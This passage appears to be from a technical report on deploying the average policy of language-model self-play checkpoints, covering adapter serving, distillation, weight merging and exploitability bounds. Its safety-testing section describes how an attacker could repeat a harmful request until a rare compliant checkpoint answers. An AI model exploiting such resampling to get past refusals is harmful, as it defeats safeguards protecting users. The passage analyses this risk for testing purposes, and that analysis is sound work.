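S-LoRA keeps all adapters in a server's main memory and copies an adapter to the graphics processor when a request needs it. The largest machine in its tests had 670 gigabytes of main memory, enough for 20,000 adapters of rank 8. At rank 64, most of those adapters would have to stay on disk.

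To save checkpoints in this form, the developer has to train with adapters from the start. Sheng and colleagues note that LoRA can match full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, but that does not show that a rank-8 adapter can accurately follow thousands of self-play updates. Any update that the adapter cannot represent adds to the approximation error in the regret bound. For runs that change all the weights, *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions DeltaZip, a system that compresses the differences between fully fine-tuned models and their common base.

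Adapters save memory, but they do not reduce the number of forward passes needed to compute the mixture's next-token distribution or the likelihood of a response. A developer with 20,000 adapters would still have to run the model 20,000 times to compute the likelihood of one response.

### Serving many checkpoints at once

Serving systems save money by batching, which means generating many responses at the same time. Much of the time needed to produce a token goes to reading the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve every response in the batch. Different checkpoints stored as full copies can't share a read, because each has its own weights. If 256 requests each draw one of 20,000 checkpoints at random, they need about 254 different checkpoints on average, so almost every request is in a batch by itself.

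With adapters, all requests share the large multiplication xW, and only the small product xAB differs. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that a single standard batched multiplication cannot combine different users' adapters, so S-LoRA uses specialised code for them. In this example, 254 adapters of rank 8 add 4.3 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of shared weights that the processor reads for each token. At rank 64 they add 34 gigabytes, about twice the size of the base model.

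On one A100 processor, S-LoRA served 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters of rank 8 and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5 per cent. When Sheng and colleagues merged each of five adapters into its own full copy of the model, throughput was 2.04 requests per second. With 100 copies, the processor ran out of memory.

Those figures are too optimistic for a uniform mixture. In the tests, a few popular adapters received most of the requests, so many requests in a batch shared an adapter, whereas the average policy uses all its checkpoints equally often. Li and colleagues found that increasing the number of different adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128 raised the time per token from 36 to 80 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. They used H100 processors and a recent version of the serving program vLLM.

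Much of this slowdown occurred because the software reserved enough processor work for every adapter to handle the whole batch. When Li and colleagues matched the reserved work to the number of requests per adapter, throughput with 128 adapters rose by a factor of 2.4. Their system can also switch from an adapter to the base model partway through a response, which makes it faster still. A developer serving the average policy would have to turn this feature off, because each response would otherwise come partly from a checkpoint and partly from the base model.

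The best evidence for larger collections comes from *Compress then Serve* (Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which assigned requests at random to more than 1,000 adapters of rank 16. Compressing the adapters into shared matrices plus a small matrix for each adapter made serving 1.6 times as fast as with the original adapters and reached 80 per cent of the speed of a single model. The original adapters must therefore have run at about half the speed of a single model, partly because the system kept moving them in and out of graphics memory.

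The compression changes the policies slightly, although it preserved at least 99 per cent of the adapters' performance on their tasks. Gabrielsson and colleagues show that similar adapters compress with less error. Their adapters came from 1,000 different tasks, and successive checkpoints of one run are probably much more alike.

A developer with many servers can give each one a fixed share of the checkpoints and send each request to the server that holds the checkpoint sampled for it. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) presents a more elaborate placement method that handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA. Its advantage comes from differences in the adapters' rank and popularity. The average policy's adapters all have the same rank and receive equal traffic, so the simpler fixed division should work nearly as well.

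These measurements suggest that serving a thousand or more checkpoints costs roughly twice as much as serving one, and perhaps much less with better software. The web application in *LoRA Land* (2024) served 25 fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to thousands of users from a single A100. Serving cost is therefore a weak reason to reject the average policy for runs of a few dozen rounds or fewer, such as those published so far.

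However, the scheduling software can distort the mixture. If it prioritises requests whose adapters are already in memory, or drops requests that would have to wait for an adapter, some checkpoints will write more than their share of the responses. Using one random draw for all requests in a short period is a safer way to limit the variety of adapters. Each response still comes from a uniformly drawn checkpoint, so the expected win rate against a fixed rival is unchanged. But a rival that can observe some responses from the current period and adapt to them may be able to exploit the others.

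### Conversations with several turns

In a conversation, the prompt for each new response includes everything said so far. If the judge compares individual responses, each turn is a separate game, and the program should draw a new checkpoint every turn. If the judge compares whole conversations, the program should draw one checkpoint at the start and use it throughout, as Steinberger's program does for a game of poker. In that case, drawing a new checkpoint every turn would repeat the AA and BB mistake with messages instead of tokens.

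Keeping the same checkpoint throughout a conversation also saves computation. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to recompute them. These results depend on the checkpoint, so a new checkpoint would have to process the entire conversation before it could answer. The extra computation is noticeable in long conversations.

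Sometimes the program no longer knows which checkpoint wrote the earlier messages, or a user pastes in a conversation from elsewhere. The program can then use the weights wₜ to choose a checkpoint, without running all the checkpoints at every token. Each checkpoint scores the model's side of the conversation once, the program draws a checkpoint with probability wₜ, and that checkpoint writes the rest. The user's messages do not affect the weights directly, because no checkpoint wrote them.

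### Safety-testing a mixture

A developer who deploys the average policy releases T models. The policy's rate of harmful responses on any set of prompts is the mean of the checkpoints' rates, so estimating it takes no more responses than for a single model. Rare failures are harder to find. If one of 20,000 checkpoints always gave dangerous instructions in reply to a certain request, testers would have to send that request about 60,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Testing every checkpoint on 1,000 prompts would take 20 million responses.

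Attackers can take advantage of the random draws by repeating a request. If 1 per cent of the checkpoints comply with a harmful request and the rest always refuse, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of reaching one that complies. If one checkpoint were instead drawn at random and kept, it would have a 99 per cent chance of refusing every time. Win rates against rival models don't measure this risk, so a policy with low exploitability can still be easier to misuse than a single checkpoint.

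The earliest checkpoints have had the least training. The first of the theorem's T policies is the starting model, which would write a third of all responses after three rounds. A variant called linear CFR gives round t a weight of t, which would reduce the starting model's share to one sixth. Steinberger's program draws its networks in proportion to these weights. Linear CFR also applies the weights to the regrets during training, and the proof for the uniform average does not cover changing the proportions only after training.

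Removing checkpoints that fail a safety test is possible at a known price. If the average policy has exploitability E and the developer removes k of its T checkpoints, a rival's margin against the rest is at most

(T × E + k/2) / (T − k)

With E = 0.05, removing 1 per cent of the checkpoints raises the bound to 0.056, and removing a third raises it to 0.325. The true increase would be largest if the removed checkpoints came from the same part of the cycle, since the remaining mixture would lack the responses that limited certain opponents' gains.

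## Training one network to imitate the mixture

A developer can train one more network, the student, to imitate the mixture using the checkpoints' responses, and then delete the checkpoints instead of storing and serving them all. Researchers call this distillation. If the imitation is accurate, the student is about as hard to exploit as the average policy.

### Which policies a network can express

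Swamy and colleagues assume that the set of available policies is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members, so they can replace any mixture with a single policy.

The assumption holds when the policy is a table. A table lists a probability for every response, and the average of two such lists is also a probability distribution. The algorithm in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) solves the game over a small set of sampled responses, so it can return the average of all T policies as a table. But a developer has to repeat the sampling and the comparisons for every new prompt.

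In games with several moves, storage can become a problem even when policies are kept as tables. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms output nested mixtures of policies, which take more storage the longer training runs. Its algorithm outputs a single policy and needs an amount of storage that depends only on the numbers of states, moves and steps. A table for text would still be far too large, because every partial response is a separate state.

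The policies that a network of fixed size can express generally do not form a convex set. Consider a network with one adjustable parameter θ, which gives the responses a, b and c probabilities in the proportions e^θ : 1 : e^(−θ). With θ = 5 it answers a 99.3 per cent of the time, and with θ = −5 it answers c just as often. An equal mixture of the two answers a and c 49.7 per cent of the time each, and b 0.7 per cent. But the network's probabilities satisfy p(b)² = p(a)p(c) for every θ. If a and c each had a probability near one half, b would too, and the three would sum to more than 1, so no value of θ reproduces the mixture.

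A real language model, with billions of parameters, is far more flexible, but the mixture is also harder to imitate. To continue a text exactly as the mixture would, the student has to learn the effect of the changing weights wₜ(u) without running the checkpoints.

A large enough single network could still play the equilibrium, at least to a close approximation, because a Nash policy is itself one distribution over responses for each prompt. In the tiny example, a second parameter is enough, because separate adjustable scores for a and b let the network produce any distribution that gives all three responses positive probability, including the game's Nash policy. A single network can also reproduce the mixture if the developer makes it T times as large, so that it runs all the checkpoints side by side and computes their weights in the mixture. The Nash policy may need much less capacity than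 that. For example, on a prompt where one response beats all others, it always gives that response, however much the checkpoints varied along the way.

The Nash policy is hard to find because self-play updates can circle it indefinitely. Without the policy, nobody can collect examples of its responses to imitate. The checkpoints' pooled responses are the best available substitute because the regret bound applies to the mixture that produces them.

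### From saved responses to a student

First, every checkpoint writes the same number of responses to each prompt. The developer then pools them in equal shares and trains a fresh copy of the starting model on the pool by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters to make the pooled responses as probable as possible. Writing π_S for the student and π̄ for the average policy, the expected loss per response is

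−E[log π_S(y | x)] = H(π̄) + KL(π̄‖π_S)

where H(π̄) is the entropy of the average policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The student cannot change H(π̄), so reducing the loss means reducing its divergence from the average policy. The minimum is at π_S = π̄, if the student can express it.

Each training example has to be a whole response from one checkpoint. The student then learns the right weights automatically, because responses that begin with u come more often from the checkpoints that are more likely to begin that way. In the earlier example with two checkpoints, the pool contains only AA and BB, so the student learns that A follows A.

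Self-play already produces this text, because the T policies in the theorem write the training responses in rounds 1 to T. In the 42-round COMAL runs, each round produced five responses to each of about 10,700 prompts. At 500 tokens per response and 2 bytes per token, one round's text takes up 53 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full copy of a model with 8 billion parameters. A rank-8 adapter is even smaller, at 17 megabytes, but keeping adapters means still having to serve many policies.

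If the developer saves only the winning response out of five, the student learns to imitate a best-of-five policy instead of the checkpoint's own policy. The COMAL runs rotated through six sets of prompts, so each prompt received responses only from every sixth checkpoint. If the policy's cycle on a prompt lasted about six rounds, all the saved responses for that prompt would come from the same part of the cycle. Drawing each round's prompts at random would avoid this.

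### Poker programs that learn their own average

Poker researchers were using this kind of imitation by 2016. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). It builds on fictitious play, an algorithm from 1951 in which each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the opponent's average past behaviour. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium. An NFSP agent has two networks. One learns an approximate best reply by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the best replies the agent has played so far. This second network represents the agent's average policy, and the agent uses it in nine out of ten training games.

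The imitating network trains on examples from a reservoir, a fixed-size memory that holds a uniform random sample of everything the agent has added. Once a reservoir with room for M examples is full, the k-th example enters with probability M/k and replaces a random old one. With a reservoir of 2 million examples, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck. Exact fictitious play typically takes about 1,000 iterations to reach that level. Larger networks did better. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent examples, the algorithm diverged, perhaps because a recent window covers too little of the agent's past behaviour to represent the average.

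Heinrich and Silver also tested whether imitating a different learner's average policy would produce an equilibrium. They added a network to DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to learn its average policy without influencing play. The average policy did not approach equilibrium, which they attribute to DQN's training data being highly correlated over time and coming from a narrow range of situations. Distilling a language model's checkpoints could fail in the same way if the updates were too large or too inaccurate for the regret bound to hold.

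In Limit Texas hold'em, the trained NFSP program lost 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand to the three best programs from a 2014 competition. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. In these matches, NFSP always chose the action its average-policy network rated most probable. During training, this greedy version lost about 20 thousandths per hand to one of the three opponents, while the version that sampled its actions lost about 50.

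A student language model could likewise score better against one fixed rival by always giving its most probable response, but it would lose the protection of mixing. In the three-response game, a student that had learned the Nash policy perfectly but always gave its most probable response would always answer a or always answer c, and its exploitability would be at least 0.3.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to NFSP. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reported that in Matching Pennies, a game with two choices per player, plain fictitious play converged in 200 iterations while NFSP needed more than 3,000. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) found that NFSP matched generic policy-gradient methods in a few cases but was typically more exploitable.

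Deep CFR, the program in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, also trains an extra network by imitation, but only once, at the end of the run. The network learns from a reservoir of up to 40 million situations per player, each stored with the strategy's probabilities for all actions and a weight equal to the round number. In a simplified form of hold'em, Deep CFR's exploitability was 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 for NFSP. As with NFSP, replacing the reservoirs with windows of recent examples hurt performance, and exploitability began to rise once the memory was full.

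Storing all the probabilities gives the imitating network more information than storing one sampled action. For text, that would mean saving about 50,000 numbers per token, or 2.7 terabytes for one round of the COMAL runs, so saving only the sampled tokens is the practical choice.

Comparing Deep CFR with Steinberger's Single Deep CFR, which samples from the stored networks, shows how much error the imitation adds. Both programs used the same underlying networks and differed only in how they represented the average. After 180 rounds of training on a larger poker game, the absolute differences between their action probabilities summed to an average of 0.012 at a player's first decision and 0.175 after five earlier actions. Single Deep CFR also won the matches between them. The imitating network probably did worse late in the game partly because it had fewer examples from there. In a variant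 of Leduc with 12 card ranks instead of three, the two programs were closer, and Steinberger suggests that the equilibrium there is less sensitive to small errors.

In poker, storing the networks took less space than storing the data to train an average network. Steinberger's networks took up 120 megabytes in total, while each of Deep CFR's memories for training the average network needed about 25 gigabytes. The reverse is true for an 8-billion-parameter language model, where a full checkpoint takes 300 times as much space as one round's text, so imitation is more attractive than it was for Steinberger.

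Researchers still train average-strategy networks. The method in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) clears its memory of payoff estimates at the start of every round but keeps a reservoir of past strategies to train this network. *DNQ* (2026) instead estimates the payoffs, solves the resulting game for an equilibrium, and trains each policy to imitate that equilibrium by minimising a KL divergence. This only works if the estimated game is small enough to solve.

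### One network with a checkpoint index

A developer can label each saved response with its round number and train the student to take this number as input along with the prompt. To answer a user, a program draws a round number at random, passes it to the student and generates the whole response with it. Because the random draw does the mixing, the student only has to express each checkpoint separately, rather than the whole mixture as one distribution. In the one-parameter example, using the round number to switch θ between 5 and −5 reproduces the mixture exactly.

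*NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design to represent a whole population of game-playing policies in one network. The extra input describes the mixture of opponents a policy trains against, so it works much like an index. Earlier methods trained each new policy separately, and one StarCraft project ended up with close to a thousand agents. In NeuPL, the policies train at the same time and share skills through the network.

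Liu and colleagues tested the design on rock, paper, scissors, where ordinary self-play cycled indefinitely. They trained one network to hold six strategies. The first mostly played rock, and each later one trained against the average of those before it. The second strategy always played paper, and later ones moved towards the equilibrium. Because these policies learned by playing, the experiment shows that one network can hold several distinct strategies, but not that it can accurately copy thousands of finished checkpoints. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a successor, Simplex-NeuPL, extends the training to arbitrary mixtures of opponents from the population, which makes the policies more robust.

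A developer using an index would have to prevent users from setting it, since they could otherwise select the checkpoint that is easiest to exploit. Computing the mixture's next-token probabilities would also still take T passes through the network, one for each index.

### How much imitation errors can cost

Let g(y) be the probability that a given rival beats the response y. The rival's margin against the student differs from its margin against the average policy by

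Σ (π_S(y) − π̄(y)) g(y)

Since g(y) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest if the rival always beats the responses that the student gives too often and never beats those it gives too rarely. It then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

TV(π_S, π̄) = ½ Σ |π_S(y) − π̄(y)|

The argument holds for every rival, including the strongest, so

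E(π_S) ≤ E(π̄) + TV(π_S, π̄)

If the average policy has an exploitability of 0.05 and the student is at a distance of 0.1 from it, no rival beats the student more than 65 per cent of the time.

Pinsker's inequality relates this distance to the KL divergence that maximum likelihood reduces:

TV(π_S, π̄) ≤ √(KL(π̄‖π_S)/2)

To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 in this way, the divergence can be no more than 0.02 nats per response. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a 500-token response allows an average of only 0.00004 nats per token. If the mixture chose between two words with equal probability at every token, the student would reach this limit by giving one of them a probability of 50.45 per cent each time.

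Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, explain when longer responses make imitation harder. They use the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which also limits the loss in any score between 0 and 1. A win rate is such a score, so the Hellinger distance between the student and the mixture is another upper limit on the rise in exploitability. If the student's architecture can express the mixture exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared distance after training on n responses is at most

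2 log(N/δ)/n

where N is the number of different policies that the architecture can express. Response length does not appear in the formula. Keeping the distance below 0.1 requires n to be about 200 log N. A student that trains only a rank-8 adapter has 8.4 million adjustable numbers, and at 16 bits each the formula asks for about 19 billion responses. The 42 rounds of a COMAL run produced about 2.2 million. Counting parameters in this way greatly overstates how much data networks need in practice, so the formula is more useful for showing that length alone does no harm.

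If the architecture cannot express the mixture, the student's error can grow substantially with length. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which some available network has a squared distance of at most ε² from the target, but maximum likelihood selects one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the number of tokens. Ignoring constant factors, a best possible distance of 0.01 could become 0.22 over 500 tokens. They also prove that no loss that sums separate terms for each token can avoid this growth in the worst case. This favours a student at least as large as the checkpoints, or a student with an index, because its target is easier.

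### Why the bound is pessimistic

The bound assumes a rival that always beats the responses the student overuses and never beats those it underuses. Real win rates differ less from one response to another. If a rival's chance of winning is between 40 and 70 per cent against every response, its gain from the student's errors is at most 0.3 times the total variation distance. In the three-response game, a student that learned an equal split instead of the Nash policy would be at a distance of 0.061 from that policy, and Pinsker's inequality would give a limit of 0.065, but the student's exploitability would be 0.033.

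For text, the gap is likely to be much wider, because most differences in wording don't affect who wins. A student that writes "but" wherever the checkpoints write "however" could have a total variation distance from the mixture close to 1, yet its win rates would be the same if the judge treated the two words alike. Win rates depend on how often the student gives each kind of answer that the judge distinguishes. Some errors even help, such as failing to learn the poor responses of the earliest checkpoints.

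Other errors are harmful. Maximum likelihood training heavily penalises a student for assigning very low probability to any response in the pool, so a student with too little capacity tends to spread its probability widely. It may then start a response in one checkpoint's style and continue in another's, which can do the same damage as averaging the checkpoints' next-token probabilities with equal weights.

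Playing the student against the mixture would be a poor test for such damage, because even a very exploitable student ties with the mixture if the mixture is a Nash policy that uses every response. A better test is to train a rival against the student, then play the same rival against saved checkpoint responses that the student has not seen. If the rival does much better against the student than against the saved responses, the imitation has added exploitability.

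### Distilling a language model's checkpoints

A search for preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no attempt to distil a language model's self-play checkpoints into an equilibrium policy, although a single search could easily have missed one. The closest match was *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model towards an equilibrium policy for the board game Diplomacy. Its learning objective splits a player's move into a sequence of smaller decisions. The paper proves convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, again for the average policies.

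Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, also use imitation, but their models imitate a fixed set of expert responses rather than their own earlier checkpoints. Their convergence theorem bounds the duality gap of the average policy, but their algorithm returns the last policy. They list this mismatch as a limitation and leave a guarantee for the last policy to future work.

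Training the student would take far less processor time than self-play, so computing demands do not explain the lack of experiments. At 500 tokens each, the 2.2 million responses from a 42-round COMAL run would contain about 1.1 billion tokens. Training a student with 1.5 billion parameters on them once would take about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 28 hours, compared with about 1,680 processor-hours for the self-play run.

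## Why averaging the weights does not give the average policy

A developer who does not want to train a student could average the weights of the saved checkpoints. If θₜ stands for all the parameters of checkpoint t, the merged network has the parameters

θ̄ = (1/T) Σₜ θₜ

Merging needs no further training and produces one network of the usual size. The developer can keep a running total of the weights instead of storing every checkpoint. But the regret bound covers only a policy that averages the checkpoints' probabilities, and averaging their weights is a different operation.

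### Averaging logits in a table

The difference already appears in the simplest trainable policy, a table with one adjustable score, or logit, for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp θ(y) / Σ exp θ(z), summed over all responses z

A logit is therefore a log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every response. Averaging the logits of T checkpoints averages their log-probabilities, which gives the normalised geometric mean of the policies:

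π_θ̄(y) ∝ (π₁(y) × π₂(y) × … × π_T(y))^(1/T)

The average policy is the arithmetic mean of the checkpoints' probabilities. Suppose one checkpoint gives two responses probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) and another gives them (0.5, 0.5). The average policy gives the first response a probability of 0.745. Averaging the logits instead gives it odds of √(99 × 1) ≈ 9.95, or a probability of 0.909, because the more confident checkpoint has more influence on the result. When two checkpoints nearly agree, such as (0.51, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.5), both methods give 0.505.

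In the three-response game, four of the eleven checkpoints again favour a, three favour b and four favour c, but each now gives a small probability ε to each of the other two responses. The average policy is then very close to the Nash policy (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). The table shows the merged policy and the win rate of the strongest rival against each version.

| ε | Merged policy (a, b, c) | Strongest rival against merged policy | Strongest rival against average policy |
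|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.376, 0.248, 0.376) | 51.4% | 50.1% |
| 0.0001 | (0.411, 0.178, 0.411) | 55.2% | 50.0% |
| 10⁻⁸ | (0.457, 0.086, 0.457) | 60.3% | 50.0% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | (0.500, 0.000, 0.500) | 65.0% | 50.0% |

The strongest rival against the merged policy always answers a. The error grows as each checkpoint puts more probability on its most likely response. If R is the ratio of that probability to the checkpoint's probability for another response, the merged odds of a over b are R^(4/11) / R^(3/11) = R^(1/11). As R increases, these odds grow without limit, so merging turns a small lead in the number of checkpoints into near certainty, whereas the average policy's odds approach 4 to 3.

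In the last row, the merged policy stays mixed only because a and c are exactly tied. With a twelfth checkpoint that favours c, the merged policy would answer c more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and a rival that always answers a would beat it in 80 per cent of comparisons. The same rival would beat the average policy of the twelve checkpoints in only 52.5 per cent of comparisons.

Averaging logits works much better on gentler cycles. On the orbit through (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), averaging the logits over one lap gives the policy (0.369, 0.262, 0.369), which has an exploitability of about 0.006, compared with 0.058 for the best single policy on that lap. A developer with a tabular policy could reduce exploitability by a factor of nine or more this way, although averaging the probabilities over the lap would reduce it to zero.

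The remaining error comes from the curvature of the logarithm. A response's average log-probability is lower than the logarithm of its average probability, and for small fluctuations the gap is half the variance of its log-probability. Normalising would cancel this gap if it were equal for all responses. In this game, the probability of b fluctuates most relative to its size, so the merged policy gives b too little probability.

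On very wide orbits, the policy stays near a, then near b, then near c, for periods in the ratio 4:3:4. The average log-probability of b therefore falls behind the other two by roughly one nat for every 55 units of learning time that a lap takes. The merged policy eventually stops answering b, and its exploitability approaches 0.15, as in the last row of the table. Because finite steps push the policy onto wider orbits, logit averaging works worst in the long runs that the regret bound requires.

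### Averaging the weights of a deep network

A language model produces logits for one token at a time, so even exact logit averaging would take a separate geometric mean of the checkpoints' token probabilities at each position. This would still mix checkpoints within a response, as in the AA and BB example. Averaging the weights of a deep network does not even average the logits, because the logits are a nonlinear function of the weights.

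Low-rank adapters, which add a product AB to a weight matrix, provide a small example. An adapter with matrices A and B and one with −A and −B produce identical models, because (−A)(−B) = AB. Yet averaging the two adapters matrix by matrix gives zero, which leaves only the base model. Successive checkpoints of one run are unlikely to differ in sign like this, but the product of their averaged matrices still generally differs from the average of their products. A developer who merges adapters can at least avoid this error by averaging the products AB instead of the separate matrices.

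Similar symmetries occur throughout neural networks. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the output. Two networks trained from different starting points may therefore behave similarly despite having very different weights. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that merging models from different bases requires matching up their neurons first, whereas variants that share a training trajectory can usually be combined with negligible loss.

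### Why merged fine-tunes often perform well

Researchers test whether two networks will merge well by measuring the error along the straight line between their weights. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error on this line minus the mean error of the two endpoints. The networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, which the paper takes to mean below 2 per cent, to allow for noise.

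Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model often meet this condition. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different training settings. Averaging the weights of all 72 models gave an accuracy of 79.97 per cent on the ImageNet test, slightly below the best individual model at 80.38. A selective average, which added a model only if accuracy on held-out data did not fall, scored 81.03. An ensemble, which runs all the models and combines their outputs, scored 81.19.

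Wortsman and colleagues built their ensembles by averaging logits, so these results don't show that a merged network can replace a mixture with almost no loss. A merged network that matched such an ensemble perfectly would reproduce the geometric mean of the models, which can be highly exploitable in the three-response game. Wortsman and colleagues also found that ensembles did better than merged networks when the learning rate was high, which probably moved the models further apart during fine-tuning.

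Developers of large language models now routinely merge checkpoints during pretraining, usually from a short stretch of the run. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints, taken only 25 training steps apart. The merged model was better than any of the six, and the report attributes the small downside of merging to how close together the checkpoints lie. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports smaller benefits from averaging late checkpoints, and the model's developers did not consider merging a decisive source of capability.

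Checkpoint averages also differ in how much weight they give each checkpoint. The A.X K2 developers gave later checkpoints more weight, whereas *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that equal weights gave the lowest and most stable validation loss. Only the equal-weight version corresponds to the average policy in the regret bound.

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) suggests that simple averaging suits checkpoints from a single run because they lie on one continuous path, so their changes from the starting model are strongly correlated. More elaborate merging methods try to limit interference between models fine-tuned for different purposes. Self-play checkpoints also lie on one path, but if the policy is circling, training reverses direction every half cycle. Checkpoints from opposite sides of the cycle specialise against different opponents, and in that respect may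 resemble models fine-tuned for different purposes.

### Close checkpoints and wide orbits

A Taylor expansion shows when averaging the weights does approximate the average policy. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) applied one to the class probabilities of image classifiers. The same argument works for win rates.

Fix a rival and let f(θ) be its margin against the policy with weights θ. Write Δₜ = θₜ − θ̄ for the difference between checkpoint t and the merged network. For small differences,

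f(θₜ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f · Δₜ + ½ Δₜᵀ H Δₜ

where ∇f is the gradient of f at θ̄ and H is its matrix of second derivatives. Now average over the checkpoints. The differences Δₜ sum to zero by construction, so the middle term vanishes:

(1/T) Σₜ f(θₜ) ≈ f(θ̄) + (1/2T) Σₜ Δₜᵀ H Δₜ

The left side is exactly the rival's margin against the average policy, and f(θ̄) is its margin against the merged network. The two margins agree to first order, so doubling the distance between checkpoints roughly quadruples the gap between the merged network and the average policy but only doubles the differences between individual checkpoints. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves a similar second-order bound for the loss. According to *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), the merged network and the average policy also agree to second order if the network's gradients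 have stopped changing.

The gap between averaging weights and averaging probabilities can be large even when the checkpoints are close by design. Izmailov and colleagues compared a merged image classifier with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities of the same checkpoints. The two models' class probabilities differed by 0.079 on average, almost two thirds of the 0.126 difference between consecutive checkpoints. They chose the same label for 95 per cent of images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87 per cent.

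The expansion could be less accurate for long texts because small differences per token add up. If two checkpoints' log-probabilities differ by 0.01 nats per token in the same direction, they differ by 5 nats over a 500-token response, a factor of about 150 in probability. Many of these differences won't affect who wins, so win rates may vary more smoothly with the weights than response probabilities do.

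Cycling creates a more basic conflict between keeping the checkpoints close together and averaging over the whole cycle, which the equilibrium guarantee requires. Checkpoints on opposite sides of a wide cycle are far apart, and smaller training steps do not shrink the cycle.

Averaging the weights of only the last few checkpoints would keep the expansion accurate, but the result would approximate the average policy of those checkpoints, not of the whole run. Near the equilibrium of the three-response game, six consecutive checkpoints cover so little of a 30-round lap that their average is only about 6 per cent closer to the equilibrium than the checkpoints themselves.

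The weights may also keep drifting when the policy cycles back to its earlier behavior, because many settings of a large network's weights produce similar responses. Averaging over many cycles would then combine networks that are further and further apart. A developer could check whether this happens in self-play by measuring distances between checkpoints and testing merged pairs for a barrier.

### Benchmark scores of merged models

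A merged model that scores well on benchmarks can still be easy to exploit. In the second row of the earlier table, where ε is 0.0001, the merged policy wins 55.2 per cent of comparisons against a reference model that always answers c, while the average policy only ties with it. A developer who used that reference model as a benchmark would prefer the merged policy, even though another rival beats the merged policy 55.2 per cent of the time and no rival has a noticeable advantage over the average policy.

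A low barrier is also limited evidence, since it shows only that the error stays low on one fixed test. Testing a claim about exploitability requires training rivals against the merged network, as it does for a distilled student.

### What averaging achieves in GANs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the best-known precedent for averaging weights in a game between neural networks. One network, the generator, turns random noise into images, and a second, the discriminator, tries to distinguish them from real photographs. GAN training can also cycle instead of converging, and developers commonly produce the final images with a moving average of the generator's weights.

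Averaging the weights can work when the parameters are themselves the strategies, because averaging one also averages the other. In a simple example, one player adjusts x to reduce the product xy, and the other adjusts y to increase it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. With very small gradient steps, the players move around it in a circle, and their average position over a full circle is exactly the equilibrium.

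A moving average gradually discounts old values, so it keeps circling, but with a smaller radius. If the memory of the average is M times as long as a lap, the radius is divided by √(1 + (2πM)²). The radius falls to 16 per cent of the original with a memory of one lap, but only to 85 per cent with a memory of a tenth of a lap.

Real generators are nonlinear, so this calculation is a reasonable guide only when training circles close to a good generator. If a generator alternated between producing only cats and only dogs, the average of its weights might not produce both. Developers also judge GANs mainly by the quality and variety of their images, and a generator can do well on those measures without being close to an equilibrium. The success of averaging in GANs makes it worth trying in preference games, but it is little evidence that averaging works when the cycles are wide.

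### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues tried a moving average of the weights in a preference game. Their algorithm, Nash-EMA, takes its name from the exponential moving average and its inspiration from fictitious play. Instead of using a mixture of stored policies as the opponent, it trains the current policy against a single network with the weights

θ̄ₜ = (1 − β)θₜ + βθ̄ₜ₋₁

With β = 0 the opponent is the current policy, as in ordinary self-play, and with β = 1 it remains the starting model. For values in between, the weights from k steps ago are multiplied by (1 − β)βᵏ in the average. The average therefore covers about the last 1/(1 − β) steps, or 1,000 steps for β = 0.999.

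The paper calls the definition recursive, but the printed formula has θ₀, the starting weights, in place of θ̄ₜ₋₁. The results support the recursive version. Under the printed formula, a network with β = 0.999 would have almost the same weights as the starting model and should roughly tie with it, but the averaged network in the experiments beat the starting model 97.7 per cent of the time.

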